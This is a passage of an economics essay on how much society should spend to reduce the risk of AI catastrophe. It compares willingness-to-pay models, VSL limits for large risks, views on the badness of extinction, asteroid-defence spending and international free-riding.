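The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley expect more than 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar.

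Their package has itemised costs of about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Covid alone did enough damage to justify the pandemic spending, without any forecast of unprecedented events. AI has no comparable record of damage, but $10 billion is much easier to justify. On their strictest assumptions, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

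### A model that weighs growth against risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction.) In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year if the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies at once if it doesn't.

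The extinction risk a planner accepts depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. Suppose growth after a takeover would be 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 1%. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same, the planner accepts a 69% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as with the θ = 2 that Jones uses, the planner accepts a chance of only about 7 in a million.

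The second result relies on a value of life that nobody's behaviour supports. Growiec and Prettner derive the value of life from their utility function and the starting level of consumption, not from what people pay for safety. Their results imply that starting consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption. This happens to be close to the Department of Health and Human Services figure, which is $611,000 for a year of life when yearly consumption is $56,000. With θ = 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to the utility function and setting it so that a life is worth $10 million.

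Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The version of their claim worth taking seriously uses logarithmic utility, and they report that even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount to lower the risk.

### Recommended and actual spending

The table puts these recommendations beside some actual spending. The dollar figures assume a US GDP of $31 trillion.

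| | Share of GDP | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 15.8% | $4.9 trillion |
| Jones, average of the simulations | 8.1% | $2.5 trillion |
| Jones, minimum in most runs | 1% | $310 billion |
| Jones, amount called straightforward to justify | 0.33% | $100 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, AI part of the package | 0.003% | up to $1 billion |
| Actual US spending on climate change, cited by Lashkari | 0.6–1.2% | $190–370 billion |
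| Actual AI safety grants from the National Science Foundation, cited by Shulman and Thornley | under 0.0001% | $20 million in total |

Jones gives no total for current spending on AI safety, but told Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". The $20 million in grants is one programme and leaves out what AI companies and private donors spend. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, claims a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of over 1,000. If the target is 1% of GDP, that implies actual spending of less than $310 million a year. A forum post is a weak source for this figure, but even if actual spending were several times higher, it would still be a small fraction of what Jones recommends.

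When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, the US was cutting spending on AI risk in its 2026 budgets. It kept its funding for asteroid defence, though that funding is itself far below what the VSL would justify.

The correction to Jones's costs hardly affects the case for spending the next few billion dollars, because even the corrected quick calculation, at $56 billion a year, is more than 2,000 times the science foundation's grants. It matters a great deal for the trillions at the top of the table, which the model supports only if the risk is well above 1% or safety is much cheaper than Jones assumes.

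These calculations also all assume that spending never increases the risk. A commenter on the forum post doubts this, because people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it, and would be very concerned if a government suddenly gave the field $100 billion a year, the amount Jones calls straightforward to justify.

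## Does a value drawn from small risks hold for large ones?

The VSL comes from small risks. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) gives a change of 1 in 10,000 in a person's risk of dying this year as a typical effect of a policy. The 1% risk in Jones's baseline is a hundred times larger, and the AI researchers' median answers of 5% and 10% are larger still. Jones's rough estimate of $100,000 for removing a 1% risk is nearly twice what the average American consumes in a year, and hardly anyone could pay it out of one year's income.

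The VSL is the rate at which people will pay for a small reduction in risk. Someone who has already paid for several such reductions has less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more and they will pay less for the next one. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a modelling study of Covid policy, raises this problem for changes in risk approaching 1% a year and adjusts the VSL to account for it. The size of the adjustment depends on how much people have to give up and how quickly they have to pay.

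### The most a person would pay

Jones does not give a formula for the most a person would pay to remove a large risk, but one follows from Jones's utility function. With θ = 2 it is u(c) = ū − 1/c, where the constant ū sets how good it is to be alive. Let c be what a person consumes over the period in which they pay, and w the share of it they would give up to remove a risk of death δ. At the most they would pay, the utility lost by consuming less equals the utility gained from the better chance of survival:

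u(c) − u((1 − w)c) = δ × βV

The constant cancels, which leaves w / ((1 − w)c) on the left. Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c, which equals 1/c, gives

w / (1 − w) = δ × βV / (u′(c) × c) = k

w = k / (1 + k)

Here k is the expected loss of life from the risk, valued in money and divided by the person's consumption over the period in which they pay. Multiplying the risk by the value of life gives k as an estimate of the share of that consumption a person would pay. The share they would pay is always smaller than k and never reaches 100%.

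In Jones's baseline, a person's remaining life when the catastrophe comes is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of consumption. If the person pays over ten years, k is 0.12 and they would give up 10.7% of their consumption each year, rather than the 12% that simple multiplication gives. If they must pay within one year, k is 1.2 and they would give up 55% of that year's consumption, rather than 120%. The table applies the formula to other risks.

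| Risk removed | Paid over ten years: straight multiplication | Paid over ten years: formula | Paid in one year: straight multiplication | Paid in one year: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 12% | 10.7% | 120% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 38% | 600% | 86% |
| 10% | 120% | 55% | 1,200% | 92% |

The two methods agree for the risks that agencies usually deal with. For a 1% risk, they differ by about a tenth if people have ten years to pay and by more than half if they have one year. A person with consumption of $56,000 would pay about $60,000 in total over ten years, almost twice the roughly $31,000 they would pay all at once.

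The objection is therefore strong against the rough figure of $100,000 when people must pay at once or when the risk is 5% or more. It is weaker against Jones's full model, which uses the same utility function and so already accounts for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. But the model's baseline answer, that people would pay 15.8% of income a year to remove a third of a 1% risk, still exceeds the formula's limits of 3.8% for removing a third of the risk and 10.7% for removing all of it.

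The excess comes from the mismatch of units described earlier. Once the units are corrected, the model stays within the limit. At a 5% risk, the recommended spending of 8.3% a year lowers the risk to about 3.9%, and people would pay up to 11.6% for that reduction.

### The same calculation for Covid

Covid gave economists a reason to value a large risk of death in earnest. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) asked how much of one year's consumption a society would give up to avoid the deaths from the pandemic. They divided the EPA's VSL of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, by the 40 years that a 40-year-old had left. This made a year of life worth $185,000, or about six times what the average American consumed in 2006. An early projection from Imperial College London implied that 0.81% of the population would die if nobody took precautions, and that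 the average victim would lose 14.5 years. Simply multiplying these figures gives 0.81% × 6 × 14.5, or about 70% of a year's consumption.

They then repeated the calculation with a utility function in which giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it. They also tried a lower death rate, based on antibody tests in Indiana, and other values for a year of life.

| Death rate | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Straight multiplication | With falling consumption |
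|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81% | 5 | 58.7% | 37.0% |
| 0.81% | 6 | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.81% | 7 | 82.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.44% | 5 | 32.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.44% | 6 | 38.4% | 27.7% |
| 0.44% | 7 | 44.8% | 30.9% |

The last column is k / (1 + k), where k is the value in the column before it, because Hall and colleagues also set θ at 2. Jones later quotes the 27.7% as 28% of GDP, but it is a share of consumption. As a share of GDP, it would be about a fifth.

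In dollars, 41.3% of consumption was $6.1 trillion. Most other estimates from that spring were higher. Greenstone and Nigam estimated $7.9 trillion even though they assumed a million fewer deaths, and Hall and colleagues say their own allowance for falling consumption more than explains the difference. Thunström and colleagues valued each of 1.24 million lives saved at the full $10 million, for a total of $12.4 trillion. Zingales got $65 trillion, about three years of US GDP, by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each. A later cost-benefit study, *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, mentions that Covid risks are larger than those behind many VSL estimates, but still applies an average VSL of $11.3 million.

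The drop from 70.5% to 41.3% depends on everyone paying within a single year. Hall and colleagues expect that spreading the loss over time would give a figure between the two. The formula also gives a figure in between. Over ten years, k falls to about 0.07 and people would give up 6.6% of consumption a year, for a total of 66% of one year's consumption. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, points out that governments can spread the loss by borrowing, as many did in the pandemic.

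### Paying most of what one has

Allowing for falling consumption keeps the answer below 100%, but 55% of a year's consumption is still an enormous amount, and Hammitt doubts that people would pay that much.

Hammitt considers someone with $60,000 to spend, a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and a 1% chance of dying this year. How quickly their willingness to pay for further risk reduction falls as they spend depends on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL falls when wealth falls by 1%.

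| Risk removed | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Hammitt finds it conceivable that someone would pay $9,210 for safety, but implausible that they would pay $48,600. A typical American household with an income of about $60,000 spends $18,600 a year on housing, $9,400 on transport and $7,200 on food, so paying tens of thousands for safety would require extreme cuts. Even with an elasticity of 3, which is at the high end of existing estimates, the person pays more than half of what they have.

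One explanation is that people keep mental budgets. Someone who sets aside a fifth of their income for health and safety will not spend more than that, even for a large reduction in risk. Any payment for safety then uses up five times as large a share of this budget as of their income, which could produce an elasticity as high as the 10 in the last column.

Hammitt also considers that the model may be right and people would spend nearly everything to stay alive. Some evidence supports this. One study attributes more than 60% of personal bankruptcies in the United States to medical spending. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues, respondents imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of staying solvent. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of solvency. The largest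 group, about 31%, did not care about solvency, while 9% cared only about solvency. These were hypothetical choices by people who were not ill, but unlike most of the evidence behind the VSL, they concern large risks.

For AI, the disagreement matters much less if people have ten years to pay. Hammitt's figures match a general version of the formula that Hall and colleagues give for any θ, with the elasticity in the place of θ. Applied to Jones's 1% risk, it gives these shares of yearly consumption:

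| θ | Paid over ten years | Paid in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 55% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 46% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 24% |

Even someone with a strict mental budget would give up nearly 8% a year to remove a 1% risk. But at a 5% risk, raising θ from 2 to 10 cuts the ten-year figure from 38% to 19%. People who put the danger from AI at 5% or more therefore have more reason to worry about how the VSL changes outside the range where economists measured it.

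High risks also raise willingness to pay, because money is worth less to someone who probably won't live to spend it. In Hammitt's example, a person with only a 50% chance of surviving the year would pay $1,950 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, about twice as much as someone with a 99% chance. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Jones's model leaves it out because people pay before the catastrophe, when they are certainly alive. The effect would return if a government borrowed the money and repaid it after the catastrophe, because only survivors would share the debt.

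### Whether people pay in proportion to the risk

Multiplying a VSL by a risk assumes that ten times as much safety is worth ten times as much money. In theory, this should be nearly true for small risks, as in the first two rows of Hammitt's table, but the amounts people give in surveys are far from proportional to the reduction in risk.

Hammitt describes a study by Shogren in which people said what they would pay to eliminate the chance of salmonella poisoning from a restaurant meal. They offered an average of $49 when the chance was 1 in 10 and $13 when it was 1 in 10 million. The first risk was a million times larger, but the average payment was less than four times larger. Dividing payment by risk gives $490 per expected illness in the first case and $130 million in the second. The study concerned illness, not death, but it shows that a rate taken from a tiny risk can be a poor predictor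 of what people say they would pay to eliminate a large one.

A survey about deaths gave better results, over a much narrower range of risks. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Liu and colleagues asked about 1,500 people in Taiwan how much they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine. They varied the risk of infection, the chance that an infection would be fatal and how many months the vaccine would work. The resulting reductions in the risk of death ranged from 4.5 to 60 in a million, a factor of about 13. People offered more for larger reductions, but less than proportionally, so the smaller reductions implied a higher VSL.

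Beattie and colleagues suggest that many respondents name a sum that wouldn't disrupt their normal spending instead of valuing the risk. They may have a mental budget for safety, or they may not grasp the numbers, as with the small probabilities discussed earlier. The difference matters for AI. If people have a real limit on what they will spend on safety, $10 million is too high a rate for a 1% risk. If they misunderstood the question, their answers are poor evidence of what a 1% risk is worth to them. It isn't yet clear from surveys which explanation is right, and wage data is of little use because hardly any ordinary job carries a 1% yearly risk of death.

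The SARS survey also shows that the kind of risk matters. It gave a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, while a survey in Taiwan two years earlier found $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung disease from air pollution. People seem to pay more to avoid new and frightening risks, although Hammitt leaves open whether they do so out of considered judgment or panic. They do not seem to place extra value on avoiding many deaths at once. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 studies in which people chose between risks to lives, and participants almost always preferred a risk that could kill many people together to one that spread the deaths out.

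### Age, income and country

The Covid estimates are lower than they would be for a threat that killed people of all ages equally, because most Covid victims were old. If each had lost 40 years of life instead of 14.5, k in Hall and colleagues' main case would have been 1.94, and society would have been willing to give up 66% of a year's consumption instead of 41%. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people of all ages, so a 1% chance of it means a greater expected loss of years of life than a disease that kills 1% of the population, most of them elderly.

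It is less clear that older people would pay less for the same reduction in risk. They have fewer years to lose, but also fewer years to save for, so spending is easier. In the theoretical models that Hammitt collects, the VSL at age 40 is about two to twelve times the VSL at 75. Surveys find a much smaller difference. In a review of 26 surveys, 14 found a lower VSL from age 65, typically by 20% to 35%, and the other 12 found no significant difference or a higher VSL. Timing should matter more for AI. A 75-year-old American has about 12 years left on average, so a catastrophe ten years away threatens only a small part of their expected remaining life.

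Estimates of how much the VSL rises with income vary widely. Surveys that compare people with different incomes mostly find an elasticity below one. Two comparisons of the same population over time found much higher elasticities, of 1.5 to 2 for American workers between 1940 and 1980 and 3 for residents of Chengdu, China, between 2005 and 2016. If AI makes people much richer before any catastrophe, a higher elasticity means they will have more reason to pay for safety.

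Few poor countries have studies of their own, so analysts usually start from the American figure and adjust it for income. In a project led by the World Health Organization, Pega and colleagues take a US VSL of $13.4 million, which is 156 times income per head, and apply the same multiple everywhere. This gives a world average of $3.76 million (both figures are in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries). Because the multiple is constant, people in every country would give up the same share of their income to remove a given risk.

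That result comes from the assumed elasticity of one. If the elasticity were 1.5, the multiple in a country with a tenth of US income would be 49 instead of 156. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* warns that the research behind such figures comes mainly from rich countries.

Jones's utility function would be a poor guide outside the United States. It gives an elasticity of about 2.2 for lasting differences in income, and it implies that life is worthless to anyone who consumes less than about a sixth of the American average, or roughly $9,000 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones uses the function only for an average American who temporarily gives up part of their consumption, and it works for that case.

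The multiple of 156 seems more sensible for a risk to everyone on Earth. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but by that measure they account for around 15% of what the world would pay to remove a small risk of extinction.

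## Is human extinction as bad as the sum of individual deaths?

The calculations so far multiply the value of reducing one person's risk of death by the number of people. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, it is worth $34 trillion to the country. The total is the same whether AI has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million together or will kill 3.4 million of them, picked at random, in separate accidents. Chevalier points out that Jones has to assume that the cost of losing everyone equals the sum of the costs of losing each person, which can be called the additivity premise.

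*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of how people and regulators treat disasters, describes how the American judge Richard Posner tried to value preventing human extinction in the year 2100. He multiplied $28 million per life by a population of 12 billion and got $336 quadrillion. He deliberately set the value of a life high to reflect the horror of extinction, implicitly conceding that an ordinary VSL doesn't include it.

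### What survivors change

The VSL formula sets the utility of being dead at zero. That hides a difference between dying alone and dying along with everyone else. Someone who dies in a car accident usually leaves children and friends, and work that others can carry on. Let U be the utility of living and B the value a person places on what continues without them, with extinction at zero. Their willingness to pay, per unit of risk removed, is then

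own death: (U − B) / u′(c)

extinction: U / u′(c)

Wages and purchases of safety equipment measure the first of these. If B is a tenth of U and the measured VSL is $10 million, the same person should pay for protection from extinction at a rate of about $11.1 million. The difference would be far larger for someone who cares more about their children than about themselves.

B can also be negative, because survivors grieve. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have a choice of four aircraft, one of them defective. If they split up, exactly one dies and three mourn. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk is the same either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. The US President and Vice President travel separately for the opposite reason, since the country wants at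 least one to survive.

Extinction leaves nobody to grieve or carry on. Wage studies cannot show which of these effects matters more, because other people survive in every case they cover.

### People who do not exist yet

The larger omission is everyone who would have lived later. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, writes the welfare of a society as

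W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt

Here E is the expected value, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, c_t is consumption at time t, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a war or a pandemic, c_t falls and later recovers. Extinction permanently reduces S_t to 0, so every later term in the sum is also 0.

Economics can't settle whether those later terms should count, because that is a dispute in ethics. On the total view, more happy lives make the world better, so extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist are not worse off. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no value, but notes that the total view also has difficulties.

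For anyone who counts future people, the answer depends mostly on the discount rate. At 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 39 billion lives in 500 years. Leigh illustrates this with Christopher Columbus, whose life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people now alive. At the 1% rate that Jones uses, one life today is worth about 145 lives in 500 years.

Jones accounts for future generations by adding a term for their welfare to the value of a present person's life. Counting one future generation nearly doubles the recommended budget, but the weight given to that generation is Jones's judgment and isn't based on what people have paid or said they would pay. Future people can't pay, so a calculation based strictly on willingness to pay counts them only as much as living people choose to spend on them.

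Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay, and want governments to include it in cost-benefit analysis. Their example is a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save hardly anyone alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives almost no reason to build it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year on them. The US Department of Justice has set a precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

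Economists often leave altruism out of such sums for a good reason. If I value your safety, I should also mind the tax you pay for it, and the two cancel when an analyst counts both. Shulman and Thornley reply that future people will not pay for refuges built now, so no tax on them offsets the value of their safety. The reply works for refuges, though the $5 figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It would come to about 0.005% of GDP, while Jones's one extra generation adds nearly 14% of GDP to the budget. An analyst who adds future people to a WTP figure should say which of the two methods they used.

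### Whether people see extinction as a special loss

The additivity premise could also overstate how bad extinction is. Chevalier raises the possibility that the public really does regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, and cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's essay *Does It Matter if We Go Extinct?* as a sign that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad.

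*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a set of studies in the United States and China, found that 66% to 70% of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither. American participants rated its badness at 5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad).

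It is hard to believe that a quarter of people are indifferent to being killed along with their families. Some may have pictured a world without humans rather than the deaths that would lead to it. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they would pay to avoid those deaths, but do suggest that they would pay nothing extra to avoid losing humanity's future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) separated the deaths from the lost future by asking 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about extinction and about disasters that nearly wipe out humanity but allow it to recover. People wanted both prevented, but most did not think extinction was uniquely bad. This is roughly what additivity implies, since under additivity the last billion deaths are about as bad as the first billion.

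The answers changed a lot with a little prompting. Shulman and Thornley report that 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad at first, 50% did so when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% did so when told to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. People evidently care about the future when prompted to think about it. But an analyst who converted that concern into a premium on the VSL would get very different numbers depending on the wording of the question.

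### One disaster or many separate deaths

Additivity can fail even in disasters far smaller than extinction. An accident that kills 1,000 people might be worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Rheinberger and Treich call people catastrophe averse if, for a given expected number of deaths, they prefer the deaths to be less bunched together. People who prefer them more bunched together are catastrophe accepting, and people who are indifferent are catastrophe neutral. Schelling's family is catastrophe accepting because they prefer to fly together.

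Standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral, because it counts only the expected number of deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates this with three imaginary environmental problems. One has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so at $10 million per life, solving any one of them is worth $2 billion. Sunstein thinks the government should start with the one that might kill 200 million, because losing two-thirds of the country would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

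Most of the surveys mentioned earlier find the opposite preference. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one survey of 222 people, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. When Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students which accidents to reduce, more than 70% chose those that kill one person over those that kill 300, although reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In Sweden, the public gave similar answers about traffic accidents, but administrators were evenly split, with about 40% on each side.

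The exceptions suggest that the type of hazard matters. One of the three results showing aversion concerned accidents at nuclear power stations, which people dread and can't control. A similarly designed study of road accidents found acceptance. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, though no study in the table covered it.

Part of people's apparent acceptance of catastrophic risk is a preference for fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that spreading risk fairly conflicts with avoiding catastrophe. Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 5% and 15%, and a policy could give them 10% each. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but the policy raises the chance that both people die from 0.75% to 1%.

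| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Equal risks make it more likely that both die, and more likely that neither does. In general, making the risks more equal raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by the same amount, call it Δ, and lowers the chance of one death by 2Δ. If v(n) is the value society puts on an outcome with n deaths, equalising the risks changes expected value by

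Δ × [v(0) + v(2) − 2v(1)]

This is positive only if the second death is a smaller loss than the first, so anyone who always prefers equal risks must accept more catastrophic risks.

Keller and Sarin gave 53 people nearly this choice. In their scenario, there was too little serum to protect all 100 islanders from a disease. It could be distributed so that everyone had a 10% risk of dying, or so that northerners had a 5% risk and southerners 15%. All but one person chose equal risks, and people almost always chose the option they called fairer. The study counts as evidence for catastrophe acceptance, but these people probably weren't thinking about whether the deaths would happen together.

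Studies have found conflicting preferences between one certain death and a shared risk. In *Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 reply to Keeney's paper of the same title, Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 subjects, 100 chose the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the shared risk.

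Keeney's result doesn't lower the value of preventing extinction, because it assumes that people's risks are independent, and extinction is the extreme case in which they are not. If AI either kills everyone or kills nobody, everyone already has the same risk, so concentrating the deaths further would not make the risk fairer. The survey results are a more serious challenge to adding a premium for catastrophe, but most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and one likely cause is that people become less sensitive to differences between large numbers. Someone who is less than ten times as distressed by 1,000 deaths as by 100 has not necessarily decided that the additional deaths matter less.

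### What spending on asteroids implies

Respondents spend nothing when they answer a survey, so Chevalier looks at what governments spend. A large enough asteroid, like AI, could kill everyone, and a country that reduces either risk also protects all the others. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money for it. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of an asteroid that was big enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

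Chevalier starts with two annual risks, about 1 in 700,000 for an asteroid that could end civilisation and 1 in 20,000 for one that could cause mass casualties locally. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so the yearly risk to the country is

1/700,000 + 2% × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

Chevalier guesses that the American programme has halved this, a cut of 1.2 in a million a year, or 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. The rest is multiplication and division:

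340 million people × 1.2/100,000 ≈ 4,100 expected lives

$3 billion / 4,100 ≈ $0.75 million per life

The $3 billion is a generous estimate of total spending. Jones uses a value of $7.5 million for a life lost ten years from now. By this measure, the United States spends on asteroids as if an American life were worth a tenth of what its agencies say.

Chevalier says the implied value could be higher because the next dollar may buy less safety than the last, DART may have worked better than its funders expected, and monitoring costs will continue. Even so, Chevalier thinks spending is probably low.

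The calculation also counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Such asteroids make up about two-fifths of the risk but would cause only a tiny share of the expected deaths. If they are excluded, the programme saves about 2,400 lives over ten years and the implied value of a life rises to about $1.2 million. However, Chevalier treats the cut in risk as permanent but counts only ten years of it. Counting fifty years would divide the implied value by five, with or without the city-destroying asteroids, before upkeep and discounting. The gap with the VSL therefore remains, but its size is very uncertain.

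More basically, a low cost per life may only mean that safety was cheap. Someone who buys a smoke detector for $20 has not shown that they place a low value on their life. The $0.75 million is strictly a lower bound on what the country was willing to pay. It becomes an estimate of the most the country would pay only if the government could have bought more safety at the same price and declined. Chevalier therefore has to assume constant returns, meaning that each further dollar buys as much safety as the last.

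### Low value, or a failure to act on it

Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones and Chevalier presented, describes the $750,000 as a revealed social preference, a value inferred from what society does. Chevalier more cautiously suggests that low spending might mean either that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or that they care a great deal but can't judge small probabilities well enough to press their government for more spending.

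A Pew survey from 2023 favours the second reading. Only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. The survey is limited evidence, since people can support a programme in a poll without agreeing to pay for it. Still, people who barely mind extinction would be unlikely to rank its prevention above everything else NASA does.

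Pandemics are a better test of whether spending reflects what people value. Leigh notes that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when Covid arrived, despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Once people were in danger, they gave up several per cent of GDP to protect themselves. Their low spending beforehand was therefore a poor guide to what they valued, and the same may be true of spending to prevent extinction.

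Leigh gives reasons to expect this from any government. The costs of prevention come now, while the benefits are uncertain and mostly invisible, because success means nothing happens. A voter gains almost nothing by studying a global risk that one vote can't change. The probabilities come from sparse evidence and expert judgment, whereas about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, so a town knows roughly how many firefighters it needs. The difficulty is greater with AI than with asteroids, and Chevalier asks how the public could tell whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is subjective.

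We therefore can't infer from the asteroid budget that people value extinction at a tenth of the sum of individual deaths, though this doesn't prove that they value it at the full sum.

### Why each country pays too little

Safety from extinction is a global public good, because a country that pays for it can't keep the benefit to itself. The amount a nation would pay to protect its own citizens therefore differs from the amount the world would pay to protect everyone.

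Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, that reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not fund the programme alone. If Americans account for about 15% of what the world would pay, as in the earlier estimate, the reduction is worth about $4.3 trillion worldwide, and a coalition that shared the cost should fund it.

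A country that looks after only its own citizens stops spending when another dollar buys them just a dollar's worth of safety. That last dollar would still buy the world almost $7 worth of safety if the United States spent it, and $100 worth if it came from a country with 1% of the world's willingness to pay. Each country does even better if another country pays first.

Asteroid defence fits this pattern in part. Europe's Hera mission, which follows up on DART, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier puts European spending per person at about half the American level, and since incomes and VSL estimates are also about half as high, Europe falls short by a similar proportion. Other countries spend almost nothing. Free-riding explains their behaviour well, but it explains the American shortfall less easily, because Chevalier's $0.75 million counts only American lives and the United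 States is already the largest payer. The shortfall is much larger when we count lives worldwide. If a civilisation-ending asteroid would kill everyone, the American programme saves lives for about $50,000 each.

AI poses a problem that asteroids don't, because people can gain from work that increases the risk. In Leigh's model, the risk of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build dangerous capability, which brings profit or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to build defences, because the benefits spill over to their rivals.

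A country can therefore reduce the risk by funding AI safety research or by restraining its own AI companies, and other countries can respond to each differently. If the United States funds research, others can use the results without contributing, but the research still protects people. If it restrains its companies, Chevalier warns, other countries may develop AI faster, especially those that need the economic gains most, and undo some of the reduction in risk. In that case, even a country that considered extinction far worse than the sum of individual deaths could rationally pay little for restraint unless others agreed to it too.

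Chevalier does find some encouragement in asteroid defence. Europe designed Hera to study the results of DART, and the United States appointed scientists to take part. But that cooperation has been cheap. The United States spends about $300 million a year on planetary defence, which is about a thousandth of the 1% of GDP that Jones considers justified in most cases.

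## Do people have stable prices for what they call priceless?

Every calculation so far assumes that people could say what safety is worth to them if asked. That is reasonable for ordinary purchases, but hardly anyone has had to put a price on a species of fish, a stranger's child or the survival of humanity, and many people say that no price would be right.

Someone with a stable price should offer more for more of the good, though not necessarily in proportion, since each further unit may be worth less. Their answer shouldn't depend on cues unrelated to the good, and it should be roughly the same when a researcher asks in a different way.

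### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known test of whether people offer to pay more for a larger amount of a good. Exxon paid for the work after the Exxon Valdez spill, when it expected a damages claim that relied on surveys. The company stood to gain if such surveys were found unreliable, although one of the researchers says it did not influence the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

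In 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. Owners could cover the ponds with wire netting, which consumers would pay for through higher prices. Shoppers were asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year. The questionnaire came in three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

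| Birds saved each year | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
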